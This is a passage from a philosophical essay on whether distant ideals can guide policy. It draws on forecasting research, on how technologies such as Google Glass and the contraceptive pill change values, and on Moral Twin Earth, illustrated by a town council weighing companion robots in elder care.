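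David Estlund, who replied to Gaus in *The Ideal, the Neighborhood, and the Status Quo* (2017), denies that an ideal must be a practical goal. Räikkä quotes an earlier paper in which Estlund calls it a mistake to judge whether a theory of justice is true by whether people can put its principles to practical use. Dufek and Mencl write in *Na cestě k ideálu* (2021) that Estlund sees finding the truth about ideal justice as a preeminent goal of philosophy. Poor foresight doesn't count against ideals of this kind. Even if no town will ever abolish loneliness, it can still be true that every lonely evening is a loss. But an ideal that nobody has to aim at isn't a normative target, so Estlund's position doesn't help people who want a target to guide their choices.

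In *More On Gaus' The Tyranny of the Ideal*, Holbo (2016) thinks the least useful ideals are those in the middle. He imagines people standing on a small hill, with a much higher mountain and a still higher one elsewhere. He says Rawls mapped the middle one, which is too remote to guide reform and too imperfect to show what perfection would be. A similar complaint could apply to viatopia. MacAskill's answer would be that people should climb the middle mountain for the view, but this works only if they can tell from the hill which mountain has a view.

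Wiens objects that the mountain picture doesn't show how anyone arrives at the scores. Gaus gives each world a height, whereas Wiens thinks theorists choose an ideal much as a shopper chooses the best basket of goods she can afford. They rule out the worlds that conflict with their assumptions about people and technology, then rank the rest by their principles, so the ideal they choose is best only under those assumptions. A council may rightly prefer a shared home if it assumes that nobody can notice a fall without being in the building, and may prefer people's own homes once it drops that assumption. If it records its assumptions with its target, it can reopen the question when one no longer holds, without having to forecast when that will happen.

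Gaus replied that the best available world may still not be truly just. He also said that distance matters because reformers must build the ideal from existing institutions. Both replies seem right, but neither conflicts with the advice to record assumptions.

### How well people forecast

Gaus supports his claim that people know little about distant worlds mainly with a model and an argument. Jones supports it with research on prediction. Jones reasons that people can defend an ideal only if they can show that its principles would still be right in the society they envision, which would require reliable predictions about the science, technology, economics and politics of the distant future. Since nobody can make such predictions, he concludes that an ideal can't plausibly be defended as a shared goal.

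His main evidence comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock collected more than 80,000 probability estimates of future events over about two decades from 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living. A typical question offered three outcomes, such as growth speeding up, slowing down or staying much the same. As a group, the experts did little better than chance, and simple rules that extended recent trends beat them. Jones reports that accuracy fell towards chance for forecasts five years ahead.

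Tetlock later helped run a forecasting project in a tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Thousands of volunteers answered nearly 500 questions, mostly about events less than a year away. The most accurate volunteers, whom he called superforecasters, did much better than the rest, and training improved accuracy. But Jones notes that Tetlock and others think even the best forecasters can't make accurate predictions about society a decade ahead, apart from generalities and lucky guesses.

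These studies didn't measure fifty-year forecasts, so applying their results to such forecasts is an extrapolation, though a reasonable one if accuracy is already poor after five years. The organisers also chose questions with uncertain answers, and some long-range questions are much easier. Everyone who will turn 80 in 2060 is already alive, so the council can allow for deaths and migration and estimate how many old people the town will have that year far better than it can guess who or what will look after them.

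Defenders of ideals could say they need only general predictions, for instance that goods will still be moderately scarce. Jones replies that many small events can add up to a large change, much as small differences in today's weather make next month's weather impossible to forecast. Rare inventions such as the printing press can also transform a society, and they are hard to predict because they are so different from what came before.

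This reply works well for institutions but less well for fundamental principles. A council that wants a night team needs to know that people will still live in houses and fall down at night, but it needs to know much less to hold that a community must not abandon its old people. Jones himself thinks people can confidently say that an ideal society would not have slavery, even without forecasting its technology.

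### Discoveries and new concepts

Better methods might improve on Tetlock's results, but Karl Popper argued that no method could predict one important part of the future. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he reasoned as follows:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict by scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow.
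3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.

The argument for the second premise is that if people could work out today what physicists will discover in 2060, they would already know it. Popper also claimed to have proved that no predictor, whether a person, a machine or a whole society, can scientifically predict its own future results. Jones shares Popper's doubts about prediction but doesn't rely on the proof, which he says may be too strong.

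Popper's argument is compatible with some predictions about future knowledge. A woman who has sent off a blood sample can predict that by Friday she will know her blood type, even though she can't yet say what it is. She knows the possible answers and can plan for each. Popper also accepted that, under stated conditions, people can predict some social developments, such as the effect of a price control on supply.

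In *After Virtue* (1981), Alasdair MacIntyre developed Popper's point into an argument about new concepts. He imagined two people in the Stone Age discussing whether anyone will invent the wheel in the next ten years. One asks what a wheel is, and the other describes the rim, the spokes and the hub, and in doing so invents it. Nobody can predict the invention of a radically new concept, because a person who can say what the concept is already has it. Unlike the woman waiting for her blood type, people waiting for a new concept have no list of possible answers.

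But people can often describe what an invention would do before anyone knows how to make it. The Czech writer Karel Čapek depicted artificial workers in his play *R.U.R.*, published in 1920, long before anyone could build them. Its audience could already ask who would control such workers and what would happen to the people they replaced. MacIntyre also thought much of social life was predictable, because people keep to timetables and statistical patterns, such as more colds in winter, persist. His argument is strongest against aims that people can state only with concepts they don't yet have.

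### Forecasts of AI progress

People who forecast AI progress find out quickly whether they were right, because researchers regularly test new systems on benchmarks, fixed sets of scored tasks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the median forecasts in a survey with the results on five benchmarks. The forecasts were about right on tests of AI research and advanced mathematics, and fairly close on tests of computer use and software repair. On Cybench, a test of cybersecurity skills, they were 20 percentage points too low. The article suggests that some forecasters judged by how hard the tasks seemed instead of extending the existing trend.

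The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports an earlier study in which experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three other benchmarks. It also shows how much forecasters disagree. The median forecasts for a set of hard programming problems were low, but the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expected AI systems to solve at least 60% of them by 2030. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. A council that consulted just one expert would therefore get a poor idea of how uncertain the future is.

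A wrong forecast on one benchmark is very weak evidence about how well people can foresee a society. Several wrong forecasts in the same direction are also weaker evidence than they seem, because a single advance in training methods can raise scores on many benchmarks at once. Even with a perfect forecast of the scores, the council wouldn't know whether residents will stop visiting one another once they have robots. That question has no agreed scoring method and no long record of past results, so there is little reason to expect people to answer it more accurately than they predicted scores on Cybench.

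### Detailed maps

All this counts against detailed maps of the future as well as distant ideals, so it is also a problem for people who want to map the future before setting aims. A detailed account of life with companion robots in 2060 depends on the same sort of forecasts as a detailed ideal, and a map has to cover many possible worlds. Even if its makers left out the probabilities and claimed only that each world is possible, they would have to know whether that world's institutions could work together, which Gaus thinks people can't tell from far away. MacIntyre's argument implies that they also can't have all the concepts for a future technology before somebody has thought of them.

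Reformers who take only small steps have no guarantee that they are heading anywhere good either. Jones thinks that without a known ideal their efforts may amount to a random walk. Gaus hopes that people pursuing different ideals in the same society will learn from one another, but Jones points out that experimenters can spend years on a promising idea that turns out to be wrong while better ones go neglected.

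Mapping can still help with near-term choices. Gaus notes that the Choice can disappear when someone classifies the worlds differently, because a step away from the ideal on one description may be a step towards it on another. The councillors were counting schools, homes and teams, so they thought robots would take the town further from its ideal. A nurse who instead asks how far help can travel may see that a robot could watch over someone at home. If so, buying a few could bring the ideal closer, provided the school stays open. She can suggest this without forecasting 2060, and the council can test her idea in one house.

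Gaus gives similar advice to a manufacturer who wants to improve a product. Most of its research teams should work on small changes to the existing design, because they can tell fairly soon whether these help. But a company that made only small changes might keep perfecting the Betamax video recorder, so a few teams should try something radically different, even though nobody can say how likely they are to succeed.

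## Whether technology changes the values by which it is judged

Suppose the council tries robots in one house, as the nurse suggests, and after two years has reliable figures on falls, visits and cost. But the people judging those figures would have spent those two years around robots, and might no longer want what they wanted at the start.

The possibility that a technology changes the values by which it is judged creates a second version of Collingridge's dilemma. In the original, by the time people learn about a technology's harmful effects, it has become hard to control. In the second, people who judge early have standards that the technology hasn't influenced, but they don't know its effects or whether those standards will suit the people who live with it. People who judge late know the effects, but the technology may have helped form their standards. Collingridge's advice to keep decisions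 correctable doesn't fully solve this problem, because people won't correct a decision they no longer see as a mistake.

### Privacy and Google Glass

Google Glass was a pair of spectacles with a small screen and a camera. Google offered it to selected testers in 2013 and stopped selling it to the public in early 2015. Kudina and Verbeek (2019), in *Ethics from Within*, used online discussions of Glass to study the value version of the dilemma. They found that people discussing the device were giving privacy new meanings.

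A woman might feel uneasy at dinner opposite a man wearing Google Glass, even if he isn't recording. If privacy means control over personal information, he hasn't violated hers, because he has collected none. But by privacy she may mean being able to talk to someone without wondering whether he is filming her. Designers who only protected her data would not address that concern.

It is less clear that such a meaning is new. In 1890, two American lawyers, Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis, defended privacy as a right "to be let alone", partly in response to portable cameras and gossip columns. The woman at dinner would probably have agreed with them, and she may have held this value all along without needing to express it until someone wearing a camera sat down opposite her.

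Online comments can't settle whether Glass changed people's values, because they don't show what the same people thought before they heard of it. People who comment also tend to have stronger feelings than those who don't, and few people had tried the device early on, so most were probably reacting to what they had seen or read. Their comments don't show how they would behave at dinner or whether they would still mind after five years. The study is better evidence of which concerns a device can raise than of how a society's values change. Kudina and Verbeek claim only a modest form of anticipation. The council could attempt the same by listening to what residents of the first house complain about and which words they use.

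### Five kinds of value change

In *Design for value change* (2018), Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, distinguished five ways values can change while people adopt and use a technology. All five could occur in the care home.

| What changes | Example in the care home |
|---|---|
| A new value appears | Residents start to want hours when no machine responds to them |
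| A value becomes relevant to a technology | Privacy matters in choosing a lifting machine, because the new ones have cameras |
| The ranking of values changes | Families who put company before safety now put safety first |
| The meaning of a value changes | "Company" comes to include a machine that answers |
| The rules for applying a value change | The council still wants residents to have company, but requires daily visits instead of a staffing ratio |

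Sustainability is a common example of a new value. People began to state it clearly in the late twentieth century, as environmental problems grew. Other cases are harder to classify. TU Delft's *How to incorporate changing values in new technology?* gives the example of the internet, whose designers built it to store information forever, although many people would now like to be forgotten. That wish could be a new value or the old value of privacy applied to a new technology.

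Surveys can also show a change in values when nobody has changed their mind. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart thought people form their values mostly before adulthood, so a society's values change mainly as one generation replaces another. Most people who answer the care home's survey in year ten won't have lived there in year one. If fewer of them ask for human company, that may be because they arrived with different wishes. To find out, the council would have to follow the same residents over time, including some in homes without robots.

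People can also follow a norm they privately dislike because each of them thinks everyone else supports it. Philosophers call this pluralistic ignorance. *Understanding value change* (Van de Poel, 2022) cites surveys from Sudan, Djibouti and Burkina Faso that found low support for female genital cutting even though the practice was widespread. In such cases, a new technology may let people act on values they already have, which an observer could mistake for a change in those values.

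The contraceptive pill seems to have helped change sexual morality in the Netherlands. When it arrived around 1963, public norms about sex were still conservative, but many people had already started to move away from them. The pill made it easier for them to act on their own views. It also had uses unconnected with casual sex, which made it less taboo, and by 1976 about 40% of Dutch women were taking it. Van de Poel doubts that a device that only made casual sex easier would have had the same effect, since condoms had existed for centuries.

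### The value or its application

A judgment about a technology combines a value with some facts, so people can change the judgment without changing the value. To find out whether the value has changed too, one can ask how people from before the change would judge the technology if they knew all the facts that came out later but hadn't lived with it. If they would accept the new judgment for reasons they already had, only the application of their values has changed. If they would understand the new facts and still reject the new judgment, people now hold different values, or rank or understand them differently.

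The history of the pill includes both changes in values and old values applied to new facts. Dutch family doctors, for example, had been reluctant to prescribe contraceptives because the available ones often failed and the doctors didn't want to contribute to abortions. The pill was very reliable, so the same concern now gave them a reason to prescribe it.

But the pill did little to change the abortion rate. According to the explanation van de Poel reports, people came to see pregnancy as something they could plan, and so became less willing to accept an accidental one. There were fewer accidental pregnancies, but a larger share of them ended in abortion. A doctor in 1963 could have known exactly how reliable the pill was and still failed to predict its effect on the abortion rate, because that depended on a change in what patients would accept. The case illustrates the value version of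 the dilemma, although researchers can't observe what the abortion rate would have been without the pill.

A more recent case is organs-on-chips, small devices containing living human cells that researchers use to study how organs work. Gaillard (2025) argues that donated cells can pass into devices with a life cycle far longer than donors or manufacturers envisioned, which makes the classic notion of informed consent almost obsolete, or at least in need of revision. Revising consent is very different from treating it as obsolete. Suppose people require consent because nobody should use part of a person's body for purposes she would reject. A laboratory that asks donors again before each new kind of use changes the rule to protect that value, while one that decides donors no longer need a say abandons it.

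Even when people's values really do change, the change may not be right. Van de Poel separates explaining a change from judging it, and says a change may count as moral progress, regress, neither, or something nobody yet knows how to judge. He sees no reason to think that the contraceptive pill changed which sexual morality was acceptable, as opposed to which one people accepted. Moral realists, who think values don't depend on anyone's mind, can easily agree. Philosophers who base values on desires have more trouble, because if values are just desires, they change whenever desires do. So these philosophers usually base values on refined desires, such as those people would have if they were fully informed.

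Van de Poel suggests treating values as beliefs about what is good, which people can revise when they have new evidence. On this view, the council's first charter could be wrong, as a first diagnosis can be, and living with robots would give people evidence as well as bias them.

### Telling learning from corruption

Agreement doesn't prove that people have learned something. Van de Poel describes the philosopher Graham Oddie's argument that if members of a group care for one another and adjust their desires to fit each other's, they will, under fairly mild conditions, end up wanting the same thing. But if one member is an egoist who never adjusts, the others may gradually come to want whatever he wants. A robot supplier could have the same effect on a care home, since it can outlast any resident's objections.

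A better test is to ask whether people would have come to approve of the technology even if it had been bad for them. Let *G* mean that the robots are good for the residents and *A* that most residents come to approve of them. By Bayes' theorem,

odds of *G* after seeing *A* = odds of *G* before × P(*A* given *G*) / P(*A* given not-*G*).

Suppose residents would come to approve of the robots 90% of the time, whether or not the robots were good for them. The council would then learn nothing from their approval. But if residents would approve of bad robots only 30% of the time, they would be three times as likely to approve of good robots as bad ones. If they did approve, a council that began with even odds should be 75% confident that the robots are good.

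The council can get some idea of these numbers by comparing robots that differ in a way everyone can judge. One model might reliably pass on messages from residents' relatives while another loses half of them. People who love the robots and people who hate them can agree that losing messages is bad. If after a year residents are equally fond of both models, their fondness is poor evidence that either is good for them. If they complain about the model that loses messages, their approval depends at least partly on how the robot treats them. It would be wrong to give residents a faulty robot on purpose, but the council could compare homes that had already bought different models.

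This test works only for harms that people can recognise without settling the main dispute. Residents might quickly notice lost messages but not notice that they were slowly losing the habit of making friends. So the council should also ask how the change came about. If the supplier programmed the robots to sound hurt when a resident turned them off, the council could tell residents this and see whether they still felt guilty about turning them off. An attachment that ends when people learn its cause probably wasn't based on a good reason. But an attachment that persists isn't necessarily based on one either, since many smokers know exactly how nicotine works and keep smoking. Elster's test of restoring the carers to one wing would also help here.

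### Techno-moral scenarios

Nobody can run these tests before the first robot arrives. Until then, people can only imagine how their values might change, and most planners don't try. According to 4TU, a federation of Dutch technical universities, ordinary scenarios often deal with moral questions haphazardly, leave out controversy and assume that technology doesn't change moral beliefs.

In *Anticipating the Interaction between Technology and Morality*, Boenink, Swierstra and Stemerding (2010) designed a method to correct this. They tried it by asking how medical nanotechnology and the rules for experiments with human beings might change together.

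The first step is to describe the moral rules people now follow and the reasons they give for them. For example, researchers generally need a volunteer's informed consent and an ethics committee's approval before an experiment, and they distinguish research from ordinary treatment. This step also covers how the rules arose and where they are already under strain.

The second step is to add the technology and work out what people would argue about. If doctors could implant tiny sensors that report on a patient for years, every treatment would produce research data, and it would be hard to say when an experiment had begun. Some people would want consent for each use of the data, while others would say patients who benefit from research owe something in return. The scenario writer can base these arguments on what Swierstra, Stemerding and Boenink (2009), in *Exploring techno-moral change*, call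 the "grammar" of debates about new technology, the kinds of argument that keep returning. One side says that the invention is nothing new or that people will get used to it, and the other says that it starts a slippery slope or violates rights.

In the third step, the writer chooses a plausible end to the dispute. For example, patients might give one general consent that they can withdraw at any time. This outcome becomes part of the moral landscape for the next round, in which a later device causes a new dispute. After two or three rounds, people in the scenario may accept something that would shock a reader today, but the reader can see each argument that led them to accept it.

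This is useful practice in noticing which present rules depend on facts that might change. But the third step is weaker than the others, because the writer has to guess which side will win and will probably find familiar outcomes more plausible. Writing several scenarios with different endings helps, but a scenario in which everyone finally accepts the sensors still doesn't show that people should accept them.

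### Danaher's map of possible values

In *Axiological Futurism*, Danaher wants to explore future values more systematically. Axiology is the theory of what is good and bad. He complains that many people who study the future expect enormous changes in technology but hardly any in values. He argues that even someone who believes in eternal moral truths has reason to study changes in values, because people's awareness of those truths can change, and she may want to protect that awareness.

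A value system, as he defines it, contains a list of goods and evils, an account of who matters morally, a ranking or other relation between these, and an attitude toward what is valuable, such as producing as much of it as possible or protecting what exists. His "axiological possibility space" contains every combination of these. A society can move through it by adding or removing goods, by widening or narrowing the circle of those who matter, or by changing its priorities. New ideas and changes in material conditions can both cause such movements.

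Danaher illustrates this with a model inspired by the historian Ian Morris, who argued that how a society gets its energy shapes its values. In Morris's account, foragers were fairly equal because they had to share, farming societies justified rank and inherited wealth, and societies that burn fossil fuels became more equal in politics and between the sexes.

Danaher replaces energy with intelligence (the ability to solve problems) and draws a triangle with individual, collective and artificial intelligence at its corners. Societies that rely on individual intelligence value self-reliance and freedom. Those that rely on collective intelligence value solidarity and the common good. In societies that rely on artificial intelligence, machines do the important thinking and people value leisure, play and abundance. Real societies lie somewhere inside the triangle. The town would move towards the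 individual corner if it gave each resident tools to manage alone, towards the collective corner if it organised neighbours to help, and towards the artificial corner if it let robots do nearly everything.

Danaher admits that the triangle model is too simple, treats one kind of technology as the only cause of movement, and leaves out moral issues that matter in current politics, such as identity. Another difficulty is that the same technology can push values in opposite directions. Danaher thinks it is probably no coincidence that states abolished slavery after the industrial revolution began, since machines reduced the need for slave labour. But mechanised spinning in Britain also raised demand for the cotton that enslaved people picked in the American South. His list of the parts of a value system is more useful than the triangle, because the council can ask how robots might change each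 part.

### Realistic changes and fixed goals

There are far too many possible value systems to plan for, including one in which the only good is the pleasure of scratching one's knee. In *Future value change*, Hopster (2022) takes this example from Danaher and asks which possibilities deserve attention. He holds that a change deserves attention only if present knowledge doesn't rule it out and there is some positive support for it, such as a well-understood mechanism that could cause it or an example from history.

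He also objects to Danaher using existing philosophical lists of goods to limit the map. Sustainability doesn't reduce to anything on Danaher's list, and privacy has changed from a mainly physical idea to one about information. Values can lose moral importance too. English people once treated birth outside marriage as a serious moral matter, and hardly any do now.

Hopster argues that planners should first ask which value changes would do the most harm, then check whether those are realistic, rather than estimate which changes are most likely. He borrows this approach from climate research. The UN's climate panel had called an overturning of the Gulf Stream this century highly unlikely, but he thinks it probably still meets his standard for a realistic possibility. Since it would also cause great harm, he thinks planners should pay particular attention to it. Likewise, if a harmful value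 change is realistic, he wants engineers to make their designs adaptable enough to limit the damage.

His advice affects backcasting, a planning method in which people describe a desirable future and then work backwards to the steps that would produce it. Suppose the council's goal for 2060 is that no frail person spends an evening without company. Working backwards, it plans for robots in 2040 and fewer carers in 2050. People tend to grow attached to things that answer them, so during those years they may come to count a robot as company. The town could then meet its goal with no human visitors, and everyone in charge might consider this a success. The council should therefore write down in advance why it wants people to have company, keep training some carers, and check at each stage whether the remaining steps still serve that reason.

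But people use their current values to judge which value changes are harmful. A planner in 1950 might well have listed the acceptance of homosexuality among the gravest dangers and tried to make it impossible. Hopster's method would have given him no way to see his mistake. It is therefore safer to use the method to keep options open than to prevent people from changing their minds. A training school for carers helps if the town's new attitude to robots turns out to be a mistake, and does little harm otherwise.

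### Experiences nobody can judge beforehand

Even with a realistic scenario, a person may not be able to judge what living in it would be worth to her. The American philosopher L. A. Paul examined this problem in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Paul calls an experience transformative if people can learn what it is like only by having it and if it also changes what they care about most. One of Paul's main examples is having a first child.

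Paul argues that transformative experiences are a problem for the usual account of rational choice, under which people should give each outcome a value, multiply it by its probability and choose the option with the highest total. When the value of an outcome depends on what living through it is like, a person normally finds it by imagining herself there. She can't do this if she has had no similar experience. She also can't simply trust people who have gone through it, because it may have changed what they want. In Paul's best-known example, someone has the chance to become a vampire, and all her vampire friends say they love it, but they may love it only because they are now vampires.

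A woman of 78 who could sign up for life with a companion robot is in a similar position, though a milder one because she can try a robot for a week first. Paul proposes that people decide whether they want to discover what the new life is like and who they would become. Wanting to find out is a good reason for someone choosing for herself, but a poor one for a council choosing on behalf of forty residents who may not want to.

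Richard Pettigrew, a philosopher at Bristol, thinks the usual account still works. The woman can treat how much she would value life with the robot as one more uncertain fact. Suppose that of 100 people much like her who signed up, 60 rate the life at 80 out of 100 and 40 rate it at 10. Her expected value is then 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 10 = 52, which she can compare with her other options. Paul objects that a person who decides a central question of her life from statistics about others is no longer choosing from her own point of view. Deciding this way may be uncomfortable, but people often choose medical treatments like this, and it doesn't seem irrational.

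The calculation doesn't settle whose values should count if the robot will change what she wants. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Pettigrew compares her choice to a group decision made by her past, present and future selves. She should give each self a weight and choose the option with the highest weighted average.

Suppose her present self values life with the robot at 20 and a shared flat at 70. If she moves into the flat, she will still value it at 70 later. If she takes the robot, she will come to value that life at 90. With equal weights on her present and later selves, the robot scores 55 and the flat 70. If her later self has three quarters of the weight, the robot scores 72.5 and the flat still scores 70. Her decision switches to the robot when her later self's weight passes five sevenths, or about 71%.

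Pettigrew's method makes the disagreement precise but doesn't provide a single set of weights that everyone should use. He considers giving more weight to selves who share more of the person's present beliefs and values. That would protect her against becoming someone she would now hardly recognise, but it would also count against changes she might later be glad of, such as becoming less bitter. Without some such limit, a supplier could win the comparison by making its robots so endearing that every later self rated them at 100. Before giving her later enthusiasm much weight, she would therefore have to decide whether it was likely to come from learning or manipulation.

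Most of the town's future residents would be different people from its present ones. A woman who gives little weight to her own future wishes mainly takes a risk with her own life, but a council that gives little weight to the wishes of future residents is deciding how other people will have to live.

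## Whether a value keeps its meaning when concepts change

A target can become unclear even if nobody's wishes change. Suppose residents in 2060 want company as much as residents do today, and the town's charter still promises it. The charter dates from a time when only humans could hold a conversation, so the word "company" may not settle whether a robot provides it. Doctors faced this problem in the 1960s with the distinction between the living and the dead.

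### Death after the ventilator

For most of history, doctors checked whether someone had died by looking for breath and a heartbeat. When these stopped, the brain died within minutes, so it made no practical difference whether death meant that the heart had stopped or that the brain had. By the 1960s, mechanical ventilators could keep air moving through the lungs of patients whose brains had permanently stopped working, and the patients' hearts went on beating. Doctors and families didn't know whether such a patient was alive, or whether switching off the machine would kill him.

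In August 1968, a Harvard Medical School committee led by Henry Beecher published *A Definition of Irreversible Coma*, which proposed irreversible coma as a new criterion for death. Patients met the criterion if they didn't respond even to intense pain, made no effort to breathe when doctors turned off the ventilator for three minutes, and had no reflexes. A flat recording of the brain's electrical activity would confirm the diagnosis. Doctors had to repeat the tests at least 24 hours later and rule out severe cold and sedative drugs, because patients in these states can look the same and still recover.

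The committee took for granted that doctors must not take a heart from a living person, and changed which patients counted as living. This didn't weaken the duty to protect the living, but people had to decide again whom it covered.

It is harder to say whether they chose it or discovered it. The report calls the old heartbeat test "sufficiently accurate" for its time, which suggests that the heartbeat had only ever been evidence of something else. On that reading, doctors discovered what death had always been. But the committee gave two practical reasons for a new definition. Comatose patients were a great burden on their families and on hospitals short of beds, and obsolete criteria caused controversy over obtaining organs for transplantation. Neither reason is evidence about what death is.

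Ten years earlier, a court in Arkansas had rejected a similar idea. Hugh Smith died at the scene of a car accident, and his wife Lucy died in hospital 17 days later without regaining consciousness. Someone with a stake in the order of their deaths argued that they had died together, because both had lost the power to will at the same instant. The court dismissed the claim without hearing medical evidence, saying that "one breathing, though unconscious, is not dead." The judges thought they were stating a settled fact, but it was settled only because hardly anyone had needed to distinguish death as the permanent loss of consciousness from death as the end of breathing.

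The new criterion spread, but not everyone accepted it. De Georgia writes in *History of brain death as death* that doctors around the world widely accept brain death, but many controversies about it remain unsettled. Fifty years after the report, the Harvard ethicist Robert Truog was still discussing why people disputed it, in Harvard Gazette's *Death is universal, but sometimes murky* (2018).

A value survives a change in concepts in a weak sense if people still care about it and agree about the old, clear cases. It survives in a strong sense if it also determines what they should do in the new cases. The value of protecting the living clearly survived in the weak sense. Philosophers have offered two accounts of how a value might survive in the strong sense.

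### The same thing under different theories

One account comes from the philosophy of language. In the 1970s, the American philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, exactly like ours except that the clear liquid in its lakes, which people there also call "water", is a different chemical, XYZ. Putnam thought that their word refers to XYZ and ours to H2O, and that this was already true in 1750, when nobody on either planet could have told the liquids apart. On this account, a word like "water" refers to the stuff its speakers have been dealing with, even if their theories about it are badly wrong. So when chemists discovered that water is H2O, their theory changed, but the word still referred to the same liquid.

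If moral words work like this, a goal can stay the same even after people reject the theories of those who set it. A founder who wrote "promote the good" might have a poor idea of what is good, and her successors could correct that idea while pursuing the same goal.

Boyd (1988), in *How to Be a Moral Realist*, developed this idea for ethics. In his account, a word refers to a kind of thing if causal links between the two tend, over time, to make what people say with the word approximately true of that kind. These links include ways of recognising easy cases and a habit of deferring to experts. They can hold even when people make large mistakes. Newton's followers were still talking about mass and energy even though they were wrong about the structure of space and time, as were biologists before Darwin about species when they thought God had designed each one.

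Boyd suggests that "good" refers to a cluster of things that satisfy important human needs, such as friendship, control over one's own life, and art. They cluster because each, in moderation, makes the others easier to have, and because arrangements such as democracy and mutual respect help hold them together. People learn what belongs in the cluster partly from experience. For example, Boyd thinks people could see how morally peculiar slavery was only after the first limited democracies gave them something to compare it with.

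Boyd also answers the objection that powerful people have often controlled moral language. In the sixteenth century, many people accepted the divine right of kings, a doctrine that served kings and aristocrats. Boyd replies that the doctrine could serve them only because people used the word "right" elsewhere for things that met real needs. A robot supplier that advertises "company" similarly relies on customers knowing from other people what company is. Boyd's reply gets weaker as those other uses disappear. If a generation grows old talking only to machines, the supplier's use of the word may be the only one left.

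Boyd's account helps less with ventilators than it first seems to. He says that when a word refers to a cluster of properties, some things will have only part of the cluster, and in many of these cases no facts or theories can settle whether the word applies. His examples include a population halfway between an old species and a new one, and the word "healthy". Medical research can settle some hard cases about health, sometimes in surprising ways, but only an artificial rule could remove all the vagueness.

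Life looks like a cluster of this kind. Breathing, heartbeat, reflexes and consciousness normally support one another, but a ventilator can keep some of them going after the others have stopped. Even if "alive" referred to the same cluster before and after 1968, that could have left open whether a patient on a ventilator was alive. Companion robots may similarly separate the properties that make up company, since they offer conversation and a good memory but, as far as anyone knows, don't care about the person they are with. Technologies that separate such properties are therefore a problem for this account even if Boyd is entirely right about reference.

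### Moral Twin Earth

Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons object that moral words don't work like "water". Their thought experiment, Moral Twin Earth, applies Putnam's story to ethics. *From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step* (Horgan and Timmons, 1996) gives a version in which the other people are Martians. Suppose that humans, after reflecting as well as they could, would all agree on a theory that judges actions by their consequences. Martians, reflecting equally well, would all agree on a theory of duties that hold whatever the consequences. Each theory captures the property that guides its own side's use of "good".

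If "good" works like "water", the human word refers to one property and the Martian word to another. A human who says it is good to break a promise to save five strangers and a Martian who says it isn't would then both be right, and they wouldn't really disagree. Similarly, a visitor from Twin Earth and a chemist from London who are arguing about whether water is H2O can stop once they learn that they mean different liquids. But Horgan and Timmons think it is obvious that humans and Martians who met would translate each other's moral words and argue about who was right.

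They also give the example of Putnam, who thought the state should pay for schools and welfare, and his Harvard colleague Robert Nozick, who thought it had no right to tax people for them. Both were sophisticated philosophers who had considered the arguments at length. If their most basic standards really differ, Boyd's theory seems to imply, implausibly, that they meant different things by "wrong" and had no moral disagreement.

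The same argument applies to people who live at different times. Suppose that by 2130 the word "company" has been linked mainly to conversation with machines for decades. The council says every resident has company, and the founders, if they could return, would say hardly anyone does. If the word now refers to something else, both statements are true and the founders have no complaint. But they do seem to have one, and the council seems to owe them an answer. So either the word kept its old reference, or the disagreement doesn't depend on reference.

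The simplest of several replies is that people can disagree about what to do even if their words differ in meaning. If one farmer wants a field for sheep and another wants it for wheat, they are in conflict however each defines "good land". This reply explains why the human and the Martian would go on arguing, but not why each would think the other had made a mistake.

Geoffrey Sayre-McCord replies in *Good on Twin Earth* (2014) that moral words do track kinds of things, but these are kinds with normative significance, which people discover through moral theory. Scientists can't tell us what is good the way chemists can tell us what water is. On this view, people with different theories can still share a subject, but nobody can find out what an old target refers to in a new world just by studying the world. Applied to death, the view implies that neurologists can establish which of a patient's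 functions have permanently stopped, but somebody still has to argue about which functions matter.

Philosophers still disagree about how serious an objection Moral Twin Earth is. Freiman's *Goodness and Moral Twin Earth* (2014) says the argument threatens the possibility of naturalist moral realism, the view that natural facts fix the moral ones. *Against and For Ethical Naturalism* (2022) says that those who apply the causal theory to moral words have struggled to account for genuine moral disagreement. In *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*, Pekka Väyrynen acknowledges that many philosophers think any version of the view is hopeless if the objection applies to it, but he thinks Boyd's own theory provides what is needed to answer it. All sides rely heavily on intuitions about how imaginary people would talk. Those intuitions are fairly good evidence about what "good" means now, but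 weaker evidence about what happens when a word's use shifts gradually over a century.

### The same role with different occupants

The other account of stability ties a value to a role that new things can fill. The philosopher David Lewis explained pain this way, as whatever state typically follows injury and makes a creature try to escape. A Martian with no human nerves could therefore still be in pain if some state inside him played that role. The council reasons the same way when it asks what its staffing rule was for before deciding whether a robot counts as a carer.

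Lawyers and doctors already understand death partly by its role, as the point after which doctors stop treatment, relatives bury the body and heirs inherit. When the heartbeat no longer marked that point reliably, the committee looked for a sign that did. The committee wrote in its report that an organ that can never work again "is for all practical purposes dead."

Horgan and Timmons object to this account too, and their objection concerns how much the job description includes. A description detailed enough to pick out one thing includes its writers' standards, while one limited to what everyone would accept fits too many things. Suppose the council defines company as regular visits from someone who knows the resident, could have been elsewhere and would miss her if she died. Robots as we know them fail this test, but only because the council wrote its present opinion into the definition.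 If it instead defines company as whatever makes evenings less lonely, a robot may count, but so may a radio or a sedative. Cohen's fact-free principles have a similar weakness, because the ones that still hold after most changes give the least guidance.

The parts of a role can also separate, as the properties in a cluster can. When a patient's brain has died but his heart still beats on a ventilator, only some of what normally follows death is appropriate. His doctors may think further treatment pointless, but nobody would bury him yet. Defining death as whatever fills the role doesn't help when one condition fills part of the role and another fills the rest.

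This suggests that people should sometimes divide a role instead of looking for one thing to fill all of it. A hospital could allow doctors to end treatment at one point and to remove organs at another. Each permission would need its own justification, but those may be easier to find than a single definition of death that supports both.

### Translating old values into new states

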